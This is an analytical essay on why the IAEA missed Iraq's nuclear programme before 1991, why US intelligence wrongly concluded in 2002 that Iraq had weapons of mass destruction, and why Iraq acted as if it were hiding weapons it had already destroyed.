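Past experience made inspectors less willing to question states. Before Iraq, the Agency had never found a major violation, and staff took this as evidence that states kept the agreements they signed. The record was much weaker evidence than it looked, because inspectors had checked only declared material. Romania, for example, had done undeclared plutonium work in 1985, and the Agency found out only when a later Romanian government reported it.

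Recruitment and training reinforced the Agency's focus on declared material. According to Findlay, member states in effect nominated the inspectors, so the Agency did not choose them for their investigative skill, and it gave them little training in the early years. Inspectors with an engineering background were more comfortable measuring things than speculating about what a state might have left out. Findlay also reports that Roger Howsley, then at British Nuclear Fuels, returned from a week of safeguards meetings and asked his director why anyone would divert declared material. The director tapped him on the head and told him he would eventually understand.

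Inspectors also lacked information that might have made them suspicious. They had to base their assessments on states' declarations and their own inspections, and could not officially use press reports, research by outside groups or foreign intelligence. Baute says that many open sources on Iraq existed in the late 1980s, and that the Agency would have known more about Iraq's apparent intentions if it could have combined them with other information.

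Press reports would probably have made inspectors suspicious sooner, but the inspectors would still have needed someone to tell them which buildings to visit. Intelligence agencies offer a rough comparison. They had no treaty to interpret narrowly and were free to use press reports, yet they also missed most of the programme. The inspectors' rules and habits can explain why the Agency wasn't looking, but the intelligence agencies were looking and still found little. Iraq's concealment and the shortage of good sources must account for much of that.

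Governments had some information that could have helped inspectors but withheld it, fearing that sharing it with an international organisation would expose their sources or show what their satellites could see. In 1991 the United States accepted that risk and told inspectors where to look.

Politics may also have contributed. Fischer suggests that Iraq escaped detection partly because Western governments favoured it during its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it also had Soviet support. Some safeguards staff suspected that if they found a violation, governments or their own leaders would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it. The evidence on governments' role is mixed. According to FAS, the United States in practice blocked nuclear exports to nuclear users in both countries during the war and, after the ceasefire, urged other suppliers not to resume theirs. Washington was worried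 enough to restrict what Iraq could buy, but it let the Agency continue its two visits a year.

These explanations depend on one another. An inspector without outside information had no specific building to ask about, and the power to demand access seemed more drastic each year that nobody used it. Findlay calls the result over-determined. Rich Hooper, who helped write the model agreement, spent a couple of weeks in 1993 with a veteran of the Agency trying to find out why the Agency had concentrated on declared material, and concluded that there was no answer.

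### The signs of intention

Much of the evidence about Iraq's aims was public. A 2022 article in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, written around the time Findlay's book on the subject came out, lists press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi nuclear sites, Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions, and the Israeli bombing of 1981. None of this led the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine Iraq more closely.

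The argument over the bombing shows how people could dismiss such evidence. Israel claimed that Iraq would use the French reactor to make plutonium secretly between inspections. Hans Gruemm, then the Agency's head of safeguards, replied that this would not have worked, because inspectors and cameras would have noticed the equipment, Iraq would have needed extra fuel from France every year, and French engineers were due to stay at the reactor for several years. Fischer agrees that the Agency would have detected any serious attempt.

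He also thinks it obvious, with hindsight, that Iraq did plan to build a bomb. Gruemm's reply addressed whether Iraq could have misused this reactor without being caught, and it could be right even if Israel was also right about Iraq's aims. Other facts supported the suspicion. Iraq had imported large quantities of uranium concentrate and bought Italian equipment for handling radioactive material, and it had almost no civil use for such a powerful reactor. France was worried enough to make the reactor's fuel harder to misuse. The Agency's staff had no authority to ask why Iraq wanted the reactor.

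Iraq's membership of the treaty also counted in its favour. According to Pursuit, people assumed that a state intending to build weapons would not bother to join the treaty and negotiate a safeguards agreement. But a state that meant to cheat had good reasons to join, since members have a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and look more respectable as buyers. If cheating states are about as likely to join as honest ones, membership is little evidence of honesty.

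Governments judged Iraq's intentions more accurately than its equipment, although equipment is usually easier for inspectors to check. Israel acted on its suspicion in 1981, France took precautions, and US intelligence presumed by 1989 that Iraq wanted a nuclear explosive. Saddam Hussein had talked about his ambitions in public, but his engineers were working behind an earth bank, and governments were badly wrong about what Iraq had built.

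### Did the Agency fail?

Some historians and officials argue that the Agency did what governments had created it to do. An essay in Not Even Past describes it as a regulator of nuclear material that was not designed to monitor all weapons-related research. Baute blames the whole international community, which seemed convinced that treaty members would keep their word. Fischer concedes that without the war, the Agency might not have discovered the programme until Iraq openly showed that it had a bomb, but he thinks the many people who judged it a failure were unduly harsh.

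His defence rests on how quickly and effectively the Agency acted once the programme was discovered, which is a reason to trust it after 1991 but little evidence about the years before. The regulator argument is stronger, but it applies to only part of what Iraq was doing. Research on weapon design lay largely outside the Agency's remit, but secret uranium enrichment fell within it, because the agreements required Iraq to declare that uranium and required the Agency to ensure that safeguards covered all of it.

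The Agency did roughly what its members had come to expect, which was less than the agreements required. Most governments had shown little interest in more intrusive inspections, so they share the blame for the shortfall. Calling Iraq's conduct "exemplary" is harder to excuse. Inspectors had good grounds for reporting that all the declared fuel was there, but they had not looked for anything else, so they had no comparable grounds for praising Iraq's conduct as a whole.

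## Why did intelligence agencies conclude in 2002 that Iraq had weapons?

United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until 1998, when Saddam Hussein stopped cooperating and they left. Without them, American analysts had much less information, and for a while their assessments were cautious. In December 2000 they still saw no major step towards rebuilding the nuclear programme. They thought Iraq could have biological weapons but did not claim that it did.

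In October 2002, US intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a term that covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They did so in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view on a major question. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, several senators requested it that September, during a debate about military action. The agencies had never written an Estimate devoted to the subject. They usually take several months to write an Estimate, but they finished this one in about three weeks.

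After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. The *Case Study* by a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb then compared the Estimate with the group's findings.

| Subject | Judgement of October 2002 | Stated confidence | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
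| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants, and its programme was larger than before 1991 | High | Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991–92; there was no sign of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, and had resumed production | High that it had weapons; "probably" for the amount | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; there was no credible sign of new production |
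| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN range limit of 150 km, and a few dozen hidden Scuds | High for the limit; the Scuds were an inference from gaps in Iraq's accounts | Iraq had missiles that broke the limit, but no Scuds |
| Drones | Small unmanned aircraft were probably meant to spread biological agents | "Probably" | Iraq meant them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

The agencies were most accurate about missile range, which they could measure from outside Iraq. They were least accurate about weapons stocks and factories, and rather more accurate about what Saddam Hussein wanted. The Survey Group concluded that he had never stopped intending to make chemical weapons again once UN sanctions ended, and it found signs of a similar interest in nuclear weapons. As before 1991, outsiders understood his ambitions better than his equipment, although this time they overestimated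 the equipment instead of underestimating it.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, so analysts had samples to examine. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. In the Estimate, most agencies called the purchase "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

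Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. For years it had been making the Nasser, an 81-millimetre rocket copied from an Italian one, and in 1996 it had told inspectors what the rocket was made from. The tubes it now wanted were of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which has the US government's main experts on centrifuges, published those dimensions in August 2001. They thought rockets were the more likely use, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

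The department's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment work as one made from these tubes. To enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, Iraq would have had to run 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. The department's analysts pointed out that no country seeking a bomb in secret had ever run so many.

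The CIA had answers to some of the objections to its view that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had used thick-walled aluminium rotors in its early designs, and CIA analysts argued that Iraq would build what it could manage alone, not what was best. Iraq had also demanded very exact manufacturing, which seemed excessive for a rocket. The Energy Department replied that engineers who copy someone else's design often specify more precision than they need. After the war, Iraqis gave the Survey Group a similar explanation, saying that engineers had tightened the specifications because their boss wanted quick results and they were afraid of him. This left some questions open, since Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for the same rocket shortly before the war. But Iraq also owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them in the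 rocket programme.

The CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center to judge whether the tubes were rocket casings. The center's analysts thought this "highly unlikely", but they did not know the dimensions of the Nasser rocket, or the manufacturing tolerances of the Italian rocket and comparable American ones. A CIA officer proposed getting the Italian specifications. In early September 2002 the agency turned him down, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

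Every agency accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts concluded from this that Iraq had bought them for one. This inference was weak because a state that makes rockets from such tubes will order more of them whether or not it is also enriching uranium. The order therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, which made it poor evidence of enrichment. The Estimate reported the Energy Department's dissent, but by referring to "most agencies" it gave the centrifuge experts no more weight than the agencies that intercept communications and interpret satellite pictures, which had sided with the CIA.

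### Curveball

The judgement about biological weapons depended on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad whom American officials knew by the code name Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants that could evade inspectors, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one of them killed twelve people.

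The foreign intelligence service that was questioning him would not let the Americans question him. It said he spoke no English, but an American who met him in May 2000 for a medical check found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 his handlers reported that he was "out of control" and that they couldn't find him. Two foreign services noticed that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the lorries took. In April 2002 another service told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of his story, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up.

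CIA weapons analysts knew of these warnings about Curveball but still believed him. His descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and three other sources, who gave one report each, seemed to support them. The Defense Intelligence Agency had formally labelled one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts began citing it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war. In the Estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible", although a reader could hardly have guessed that they meant only that such plants could work.

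CIA officers who handled relations with the foreign intelligence service opposed relying on Curveball. Their division chief recalled that a representative of the service told him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. That December, one of the chief's officers argued with a weapons analyst in a heated meeting about whether to rely on Curveball, and the analyst won. The division chief said he later warned the CIA's deputy director in person, and its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The deputy director did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The Commission did not settle whose account was right, but it was confident that the deputy director had heard doubts in some form. It found no evidence that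 CIA leaders passed any doubts on to Powell, who used Curveball's story in his speech.

In May 2003 CIA analysts thought two captured trailers were the mobile plants. The Survey Group later judged that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had started there, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. They concluded that he had probably invented the whole story to get permanent asylum.

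### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a deal in which Niger would sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The agency sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about it. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but he also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he had taken to mean uranium. Both those who believed the reports and those who doubted them could therefore cite the trip.

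The report about uranium from Niger mattered less to the Estimate than its later fame suggests. The agencies mentioned it, said they could not confirm that Iraq had obtained any uranium, and left it out of their main judgements. Only the Energy Department gave it much weight. The department's analysts rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but still agreed that it was, partly because of the Niger report. This was an odd position, and the Commission criticises it.

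A few days after the Estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to document the deal. The State Department's analysts soon told other agencies that they doubted the papers were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months, and meanwhile kept giving officials their earlier assessment without mentioning the doubts. President Bush said in his State of the Union address of 28 January 2003 that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, and attributed the claim to the British government, which had published it in September 2002.

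When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers from the United States, its staff saw at once that they were forgeries. The signatures and letterheads were wrong, and one page referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that date was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April, after the invasion. The Survey Group found only one offer of uranium to Iraq after 1991. It came from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraqi diplomats had told him that Iraq could not buy uranium because of sanctions.

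### From hypothesis to presumption

Someone in government had noticed faults in each of the three pieces of evidence at the time. According to the Commission, these faults carried so little weight because analysts had, over the years, come to presume what began as a reasonable hypothesis. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden whole programmes, and could not account for stocks it had once declared, so it probably still had something. Once analysts presumed this, they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons, when they should have wanted proof that it had some. CIA nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

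Once analysts presumed that Iraq was guilty, they could read contrary evidence as deception. They treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story", and thought the wall in the satellite pictures might be a temporary one built to deceive. In a memorandum on the mobile plants, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden them. Analysts had counted Iraq's earlier obstruction against it, but when it let inspectors back in during 2002, they thought it had agreed partly because it was confident of fooling the inspectors.

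Treating denials and empty searches as evidence of guilt is an error of logic as well as of attitude. A state that is buying tubes for rockets will say so almost every time it is asked, and a state that is lying about centrifuges can't say so more often than that. The statement therefore doesn't support the centrifuge explanation, and it may count slightly against it. The same is true of a search that finds nothing, since that is always the result in a country without weapons. Suspecting deception is a good reason to give such evidence little weight, but never a reason to count it as support for guilt.

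The agencies were also more confident about chemical weapons than their evidence justified, because they built one inference on another. Satellite pictures from the spring of 2002 showed tanker lorries at Iraqi ammunition depots, of a type Iraq had once used with chemical weapons. Analysts inferred that the lorries were there for chemical weapons. From the number of lorries they inferred that Iraq had already issued such weapons to its forces, and from that they inferred that it must have started making them again. If each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right (an invented figure), all three would have had about a 51 percent chance of being right. The Estimate stated without qualification that Iraq had resumed production.

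The first step was wrong. The lorries were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work at the depots, and such vehicles can also carry water for fighting fires. Even the apparent increase in traffic may not have been real, because analysts started to notice more lorries just when the United States began photographing many more sites, in March 2002, and many analysts did not know about that change.

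The stockpile estimate had a similar weakness. Its lower end came largely from the gap between the chemicals and munitions Iraq had once had and those it could show it had used or destroyed. Like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, such a gap does not necessarily mean a hidden store, and Iraq had destroyed its stock in secret without documenting it properly.

Mistakes about one type of weapon also led to mistakes about others. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. Meanwhile, agencies in different countries were exchanging reports without naming the sources, so several governments could think they were confirming one another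 when they were repeating the same informant's claims.

Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, describe the same presumption among the people who collected intelligence. The four were former senior intelligence officers writing under contract to the agencies, but they still criticised them severely. Collectors received detailed lists of what analysts needed to know about Iraq's weapons programmes, all based on the assumption that the programmes existed, and nobody asked the collectors to check whether they did. Several human sources told the CIA before the war that Iraq had no such weapons left, but officers tended to dismiss them as spreading disinformation.

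### The lesson of 1991

Analysts understandably discounted reassuring evidence because they had trusted it before the Gulf War and been wrong. In 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq also admitted to a biological weapons programme much larger than analysts had estimated. The National Intelligence Council later said that during 2002 analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

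The Estimate shows the influence of that experience. In its main judgements, the agencies said they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its concealment, and they cited what came to light after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide. A few lines later they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. With 1991 in mind, they took that lack as a sign that they were missing something rather than as a reason for doubt.

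The experience of 1991 taught analysts that they could miss a large programme, but it did not show that one existed in 2002. After 1991, inspectors had gone almost anywhere for seven years, and bombing and sanctions had wrecked much of what Iraq had built. Finding nothing was therefore stronger evidence against a programme in 2002 than in 1990, but analysts gave it less weight.

The approach of war also led analysts to lean towards the worst case, because they expected American soldiers to face whatever weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst is a defensible way to decide how many gas masks soldiers need. But the analysts did not tell readers of the Estimate that they were doing this, so the worst case looked like their best guess.

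### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, under a Security Council resolution that let them go anywhere without notice. UNMOVIC, a new UN body led by Hans Blix, looked for biological and chemical weapons and banned missiles. By its own count it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003, and 88 of the sites were new to inspectors. The IAEA, which dealt with nuclear matters, had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

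On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. The IAEA agreed with the Energy Department that the tubes were probably for rockets, and reported that the Niger papers were not authentic. UNMOVIC found a small number of empty chemical warheads, as well as missiles that flew further than 150 kilometres, which it began destroying. Blix reported no evidence of mobile biological plants, but he did not clear Iraq. It had still not accounted for large quantities of chemical and biological agent, and he said that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

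France, Germany and Russia saw these results as a reason to continue the inspections, while the American and British governments took them as a sign that Iraq was still concealing things. On 16 March Vice President Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong and that the Agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. His criticism was fair for the 1980s, but in 2003 the Agency was right about the tubes, which the CIA had misjudged, and about the forgeries, which the CIA had been slow to examine.

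As in 1990, how much a failed search should have changed a government's estimate depended on how likely inspectors were to find weapons if they existed. Suppose a government was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons. If it thought inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden stock, their failure to find one should have lowered its estimate to 89 percent. With a 50 percent chance, the estimate should have fallen to about 82 percent, and with a 90 percent chance, to about 47 percent.

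Inspectors were more likely to find a nuclear programme than biological or chemical weapons. A few lorries or a store of anthrax might escape hundreds of visits, but a revived enrichment programme would need buildings, power, imported equipment and many engineers. The American case for such a programme also rested on specific items that inspectors could check. Finding nothing was therefore much stronger evidence against a nuclear programme than against biological weapons. By early March, a government that assessed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons separately could have largely abandoned its belief in a nuclear programme while still suspecting that Iraq had hidden some germs or gas.

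### Did politicians press the analysts?

The Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, though many people suspected that they had written what the White House wanted to hear. Every analyst it interviewed denied that pressure had changed any judgement, and the Commission blamed thin information and poor analysis. The timing gives this conclusion some support, since Curveball's reports were already raising estimates of the biological threat in 2000, before President Bush took office. Intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons.

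Such denials are not conclusive, because an analyst who had slanted a judgement to please a superior would have good reason to hide it, and might not have realised it. One piece of testimony also casts some doubt on the finding. The Energy Department's analyst at the meetings on the Estimate said there had been no pressure to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but he conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not doing so. A former senior intelligence officer thought the department's position made sense only politically.

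The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argues in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) that officials exaggerated the threat from Iraq when speaking to the public. He says they could do this because they controlled which secret information was released and because people tend to defer to a president on matters of war. This could be true even if nobody pressured the analysts. The Commission could not have settled the question because its mandate did not cover how policymakers used intelligence.

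The public record supports Kaufmann on some points. Cheney said in a speech on 26 August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, two weeks before the request for the Estimate. The intelligence agencies contributed to the problem too. According to the Senate committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, Tenet published an unclassified paper three days after the secret Estimate, similar in substance but much less detailed. The secret version opens "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits "We judge that", so it states an opinion as fact.

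Kerr and colleagues doubt that officials' enthusiasm shaped the weapons judgements. They argue that policymakers deferred to the agencies on weapons because classified and technical information seemed to give the agencies special expertise. The same policymakers took little notice of the agencies' largely accurate assessments of how Iraq might fare after Saddam Hussein. This might show deference on one subject and indifference on the other, as Kerr and colleagues seem to think, but it could also mean that policymakers accepted the advice that suited them.

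### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that the official inquiries overestimated how much better methods would have helped. He thought better analysts would have been less certain but would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons, because that was the most plausible explanation of its behavior given the evidence at the time. Sound methods can produce a wrong answer when the truth is improbable, and it was improbable that a ruler would destroy his weapons and then act as though he still had them.

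The Commission comes close to agreeing. It does not blame analysts for failing to discover that Iraq had disarmed, which only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew. Many of his generals learned it from him only in December 2002, and some still didn't believe it. The Commission criticizes the agencies for not producing a single paper in twelve years that examined the possibility. It concedes that such a paper would probably not have changed their conclusion, though it might have led them to question bad sources harder and would have shown officials that there was another explanation.

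Jervis's argument is convincing for the general belief that Iraq had kept some chemical or biological weapons, but less so for the specific claims that made the Estimate alarming. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which pressed the nuclear claim hardest, said that without the tubes they would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts could have established from facts the government already had that the tubes were probably for rockets, so better work would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion. Without Curveball, analysts would have had little reason to go beyond their older view that Iraq could have biological weapons, and without the lorries they would have had little evidence that it was making chemical ones.

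A careful Estimate would have reported that Iraq had probably kept some old chemical or biological weapons, that there was no good evidence of new production, and that the case for a nuclear programme was weak. It would still have been wrong about the old weapons, but it would have described a much smaller danger.

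## Why did Iraq behave as if it were hiding weapons it no longer had?

Jervis's defence of the analysts rests on how strange Iraq's conduct was. A ruler who had destroyed his weapons had good reason to prove it, yet Saddam Hussein's officials withheld documents, blocked inspectors and changed their story when caught. In 2003 the invading forces captured many of his government's records, including tapes he had made of meetings with his advisers, and interrogators later questioned him and his ministers. Researchers using this material agree on most of what Iraq did but disagree about why.

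### Destruction without proof

In April 1991 the Security Council made disarmament a condition for lifting economic sanctions on Iraq. Saddam's first instinct was to restart the centrifuge programme, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of why threats between states often fail. The threat of another attack changed his mind, and that summer Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks of banned weapons.

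Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the supervisor of the weapons programmes, had advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Officials therefore destroyed or dismantled most of what they had not declared, along with records that could have shown what became of it. They expected the inspections to end quickly because nothing would be left to contradict Iraq's false declarations. But destroying the records also removed Iraq's means of proving that it had given up the weapons.

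Iraq worked hard to hide its past weapons work. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge research, had to disguise the purpose of his laboratory at Rashdiya. Workers stripped it bare, removed topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable enriched uranium. At Al-Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on weapon design, inspectors demanded either better answers about the site or the destruction of eight buildings. Saddam let them destroy the buildings. Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors had shown that they knew about it, a habit American officials called "cheat and retreat".

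Iraq was still hiding some things that did exist. According to the Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Iraq invented an elaborate cover story for Al Hakam, its main plant for making biological agents, and kept developing the site. It did not destroy its remaining biological facilities, under UN supervision, until 1996. Before then, an inspector who suspected Iraq of hiding a biological capability was right, although the weapons were gone.

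In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had once had a biological weapons programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, and he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers that Iraq had put them into missile warheads. Within a week an Iraqi official had listed the programmes Kamel knew about, noting which ones Iraq had declared, and the leadership had ordered officials to release information without restrictions. Officials packed hidden documents, computer disks and videotapes into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm. On 18 August a security officer hinted to inspectors that they should look there, which allowed Baghdad to blame the concealment on Kamel.

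CIA analysts concluded in 2004 that the henhouse disclosure had been a genuine attempt to come clean "while saving face", and that major concealment had ended in 1995, but at the time the disclosure looked like another trick. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar notice, points out that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam had ordered full cooperation. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

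### The cheater's dilemma

The speaker at that seminar was Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's leaders had two bad options. If they kept denying what they had done, inspectors would keep finding gaps in their account and the sanctions would stay. If they admitted more, they would confirm that they had been lying, which would also make sanctions relief unlikely.

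In one small case from the missile programme, Iraq made itself look guilty by hiding evidence that would have helped to clear it. It had documents showing how it had used up and destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles. But the documents also showed that Iraq had made its own oxidiser for the missiles before 1991, which it had not admitted, so Saddam hid them. This left inspectors with propellant that was unaccounted for. In 2002, American agencies inferred from gaps like this that Iraq still had a few dozen Scuds.

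At a recorded meeting of Iraq's leaders in May 1995, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, recommended admitting to the past biological programme. He thought that France and Russia wanted to help Iraq but could not defend such a large omission. Kamel warned against saying that Iraq had put the agents into weapons, though he told the inspectors this himself three months later. He wanted the specialists to find another way to account for 17 tons of biological material that Iraq had already destroyed.

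Iraq told more of the truth in 1995 than ever before, but outsiders trusted it less afterward, which suggests that its leaders had been right to worry. The disclosures showed that Iraq had gone further than inspectors suspected in putting biological agents into bombs, warheads and spray tanks. According to a later CIA account, the news strengthened Iraq's reputation as an "efficient deceiver".

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not rely on his subordinates to carry out his policy. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving orders cannot fully watch or control the people who are supposed to obey them. Iraqi officials feared that a new disclosure might anger Saddam even when he had authorised it, and that was far more dangerous than the trouble with inspectors they risked by keeping quiet. They had some reason for caution. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan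 told the Survey Group that in 2002 Saddam put his son Qusay on a committee as a watchdog because he was unhappy with how much it had conceded to the UN.

Officials' fear can explain why an order to cooperate did not produce full cooperation after 1995, but it explains less about earlier years, when officials hid things largely because Saddam wanted them hidden.

### A bluff to deter Iran?

The Survey Group, which Charles Duelfer led when it reported, concluded instead that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from Iran's much larger army in the 1980s, and he feared that inspections would expose how weak Iraq had become. He thought the UN's failure to reach a clear conclusion made Iran hesitate. He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

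*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows how a policy of ambiguity about weapons could be rational. It cites an American study reporting that Saddam told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

In the model, a big power may attack a small power that may have tried to build weapons. Some leaders of the big power would attack whatever they knew about its weapons, and others never would. Opportunists would attack an unarmed country but usually not an armed one. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an opportunist attacks whenever they find nothing, which gives the small power a strong reason to arm. If the small power keeps inspectors out, an opportunist has to guess whether it is armed.

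The payoffs determine how much doubt is enough. Let g be the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country, w the extra cost of attacking an armed one, and t the cost of leaving an armed one alone. If the big power thinks the country is armed with probability q, attacking brings it an average of g − qw, and holding back brings it −qt. It does better to hold back when

q > g/(w − t)

If g is 3, w is 12 and t is 2, which are invented values, the big power holds back as long as it thinks the chance that the small power has weapons is above 30 percent. The small power then gets some of the protection of weapons without building them. Because it has less reason to build any, the big power may be better off too. This is a reason not to assume that more inspection always makes the world safer, though it holds only for some payoffs.

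Iraq's position was harder than this, because one enemy might exploit its weakness and another might attack to stop it becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a later paper, models such a case. Suppose Iran would attack if it thought the chance of weapons was below 30 percent, and the United States would attack if it thought the chance was above 70 percent. Any shared estimate between those figures would keep Iraq safe. If the United States then became more fearful and lowered its limit to 25 percent, no shared estimate would deter both. Something like this may have happened after the attacks of September 2001. The Survey Group thought that Iraq's leaders failed to understand how much American attitudes had changed.

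The evidence that Saddam was bluffing is weak. Much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and even they did not describe an agreed policy. One former minister said that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing, and blamed Saddam's ego for his refusal to admit that the programme had failed. The Survey Group also found that from 1998 Iraqi leaders saw Iran as more of a long-term danger than an imminent one. Pauly later studied the captured records and found no new evidence for the bluff. He thinks Iraq simply did not want to admit the extent of its past weapons work to the United States and its allies.

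One recording he quotes dates from late 1998, about a week before the air strikes. Saddam worried that even his own comrades might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." In the same speech he complained that Iraq had met 95 percent of the UN's demands and got nothing for it. He could have resented this and still found doubt about Iraq's weapons useful against Iran. But a wish to deter Iran would not explain why he hid old propellant records or had officials leave boxes in a henhouse. If the bluff was real, it probably made him less eager to clear things up, but he concealed things mostly for other reasons.

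### No reward for complying

A threat meant to change someone's behaviour has to include a promise that compliance will bring relief. Pauly argues that whatever makes the threat more believable tends to make the promise less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A state that gathers an army on another's border shows that it will attack, but it also gives its target reason to fear being attacked even after complying.

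Iraq's incentive to be honest depended on how much more likely punishment was if it cheated, as with a state that may be punished for a false alarm. Suppose Iraq's leaders thought sanctions were certain to continue if they withheld information and 95 percent likely to continue if they disclosed everything. Disclosure would then raise their chance of relief by only 5 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if the sanctions hurt them more than 20 times as much as the disclosure itself.

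Saddam doubted from early on that disarming would bring relief from sanctions. In August 1991 he told his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. Later in the decade he said his choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. One adviser compared waiting for relief to the war with Iran, which every year they had expected to end.

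American policy gave Iraqi leaders reason to doubt that disarming would end sanctions. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal. Rolf Ekeus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that his strategy needed a credible offer to lift sanctions, but that making one was too politically risky for any American leader.

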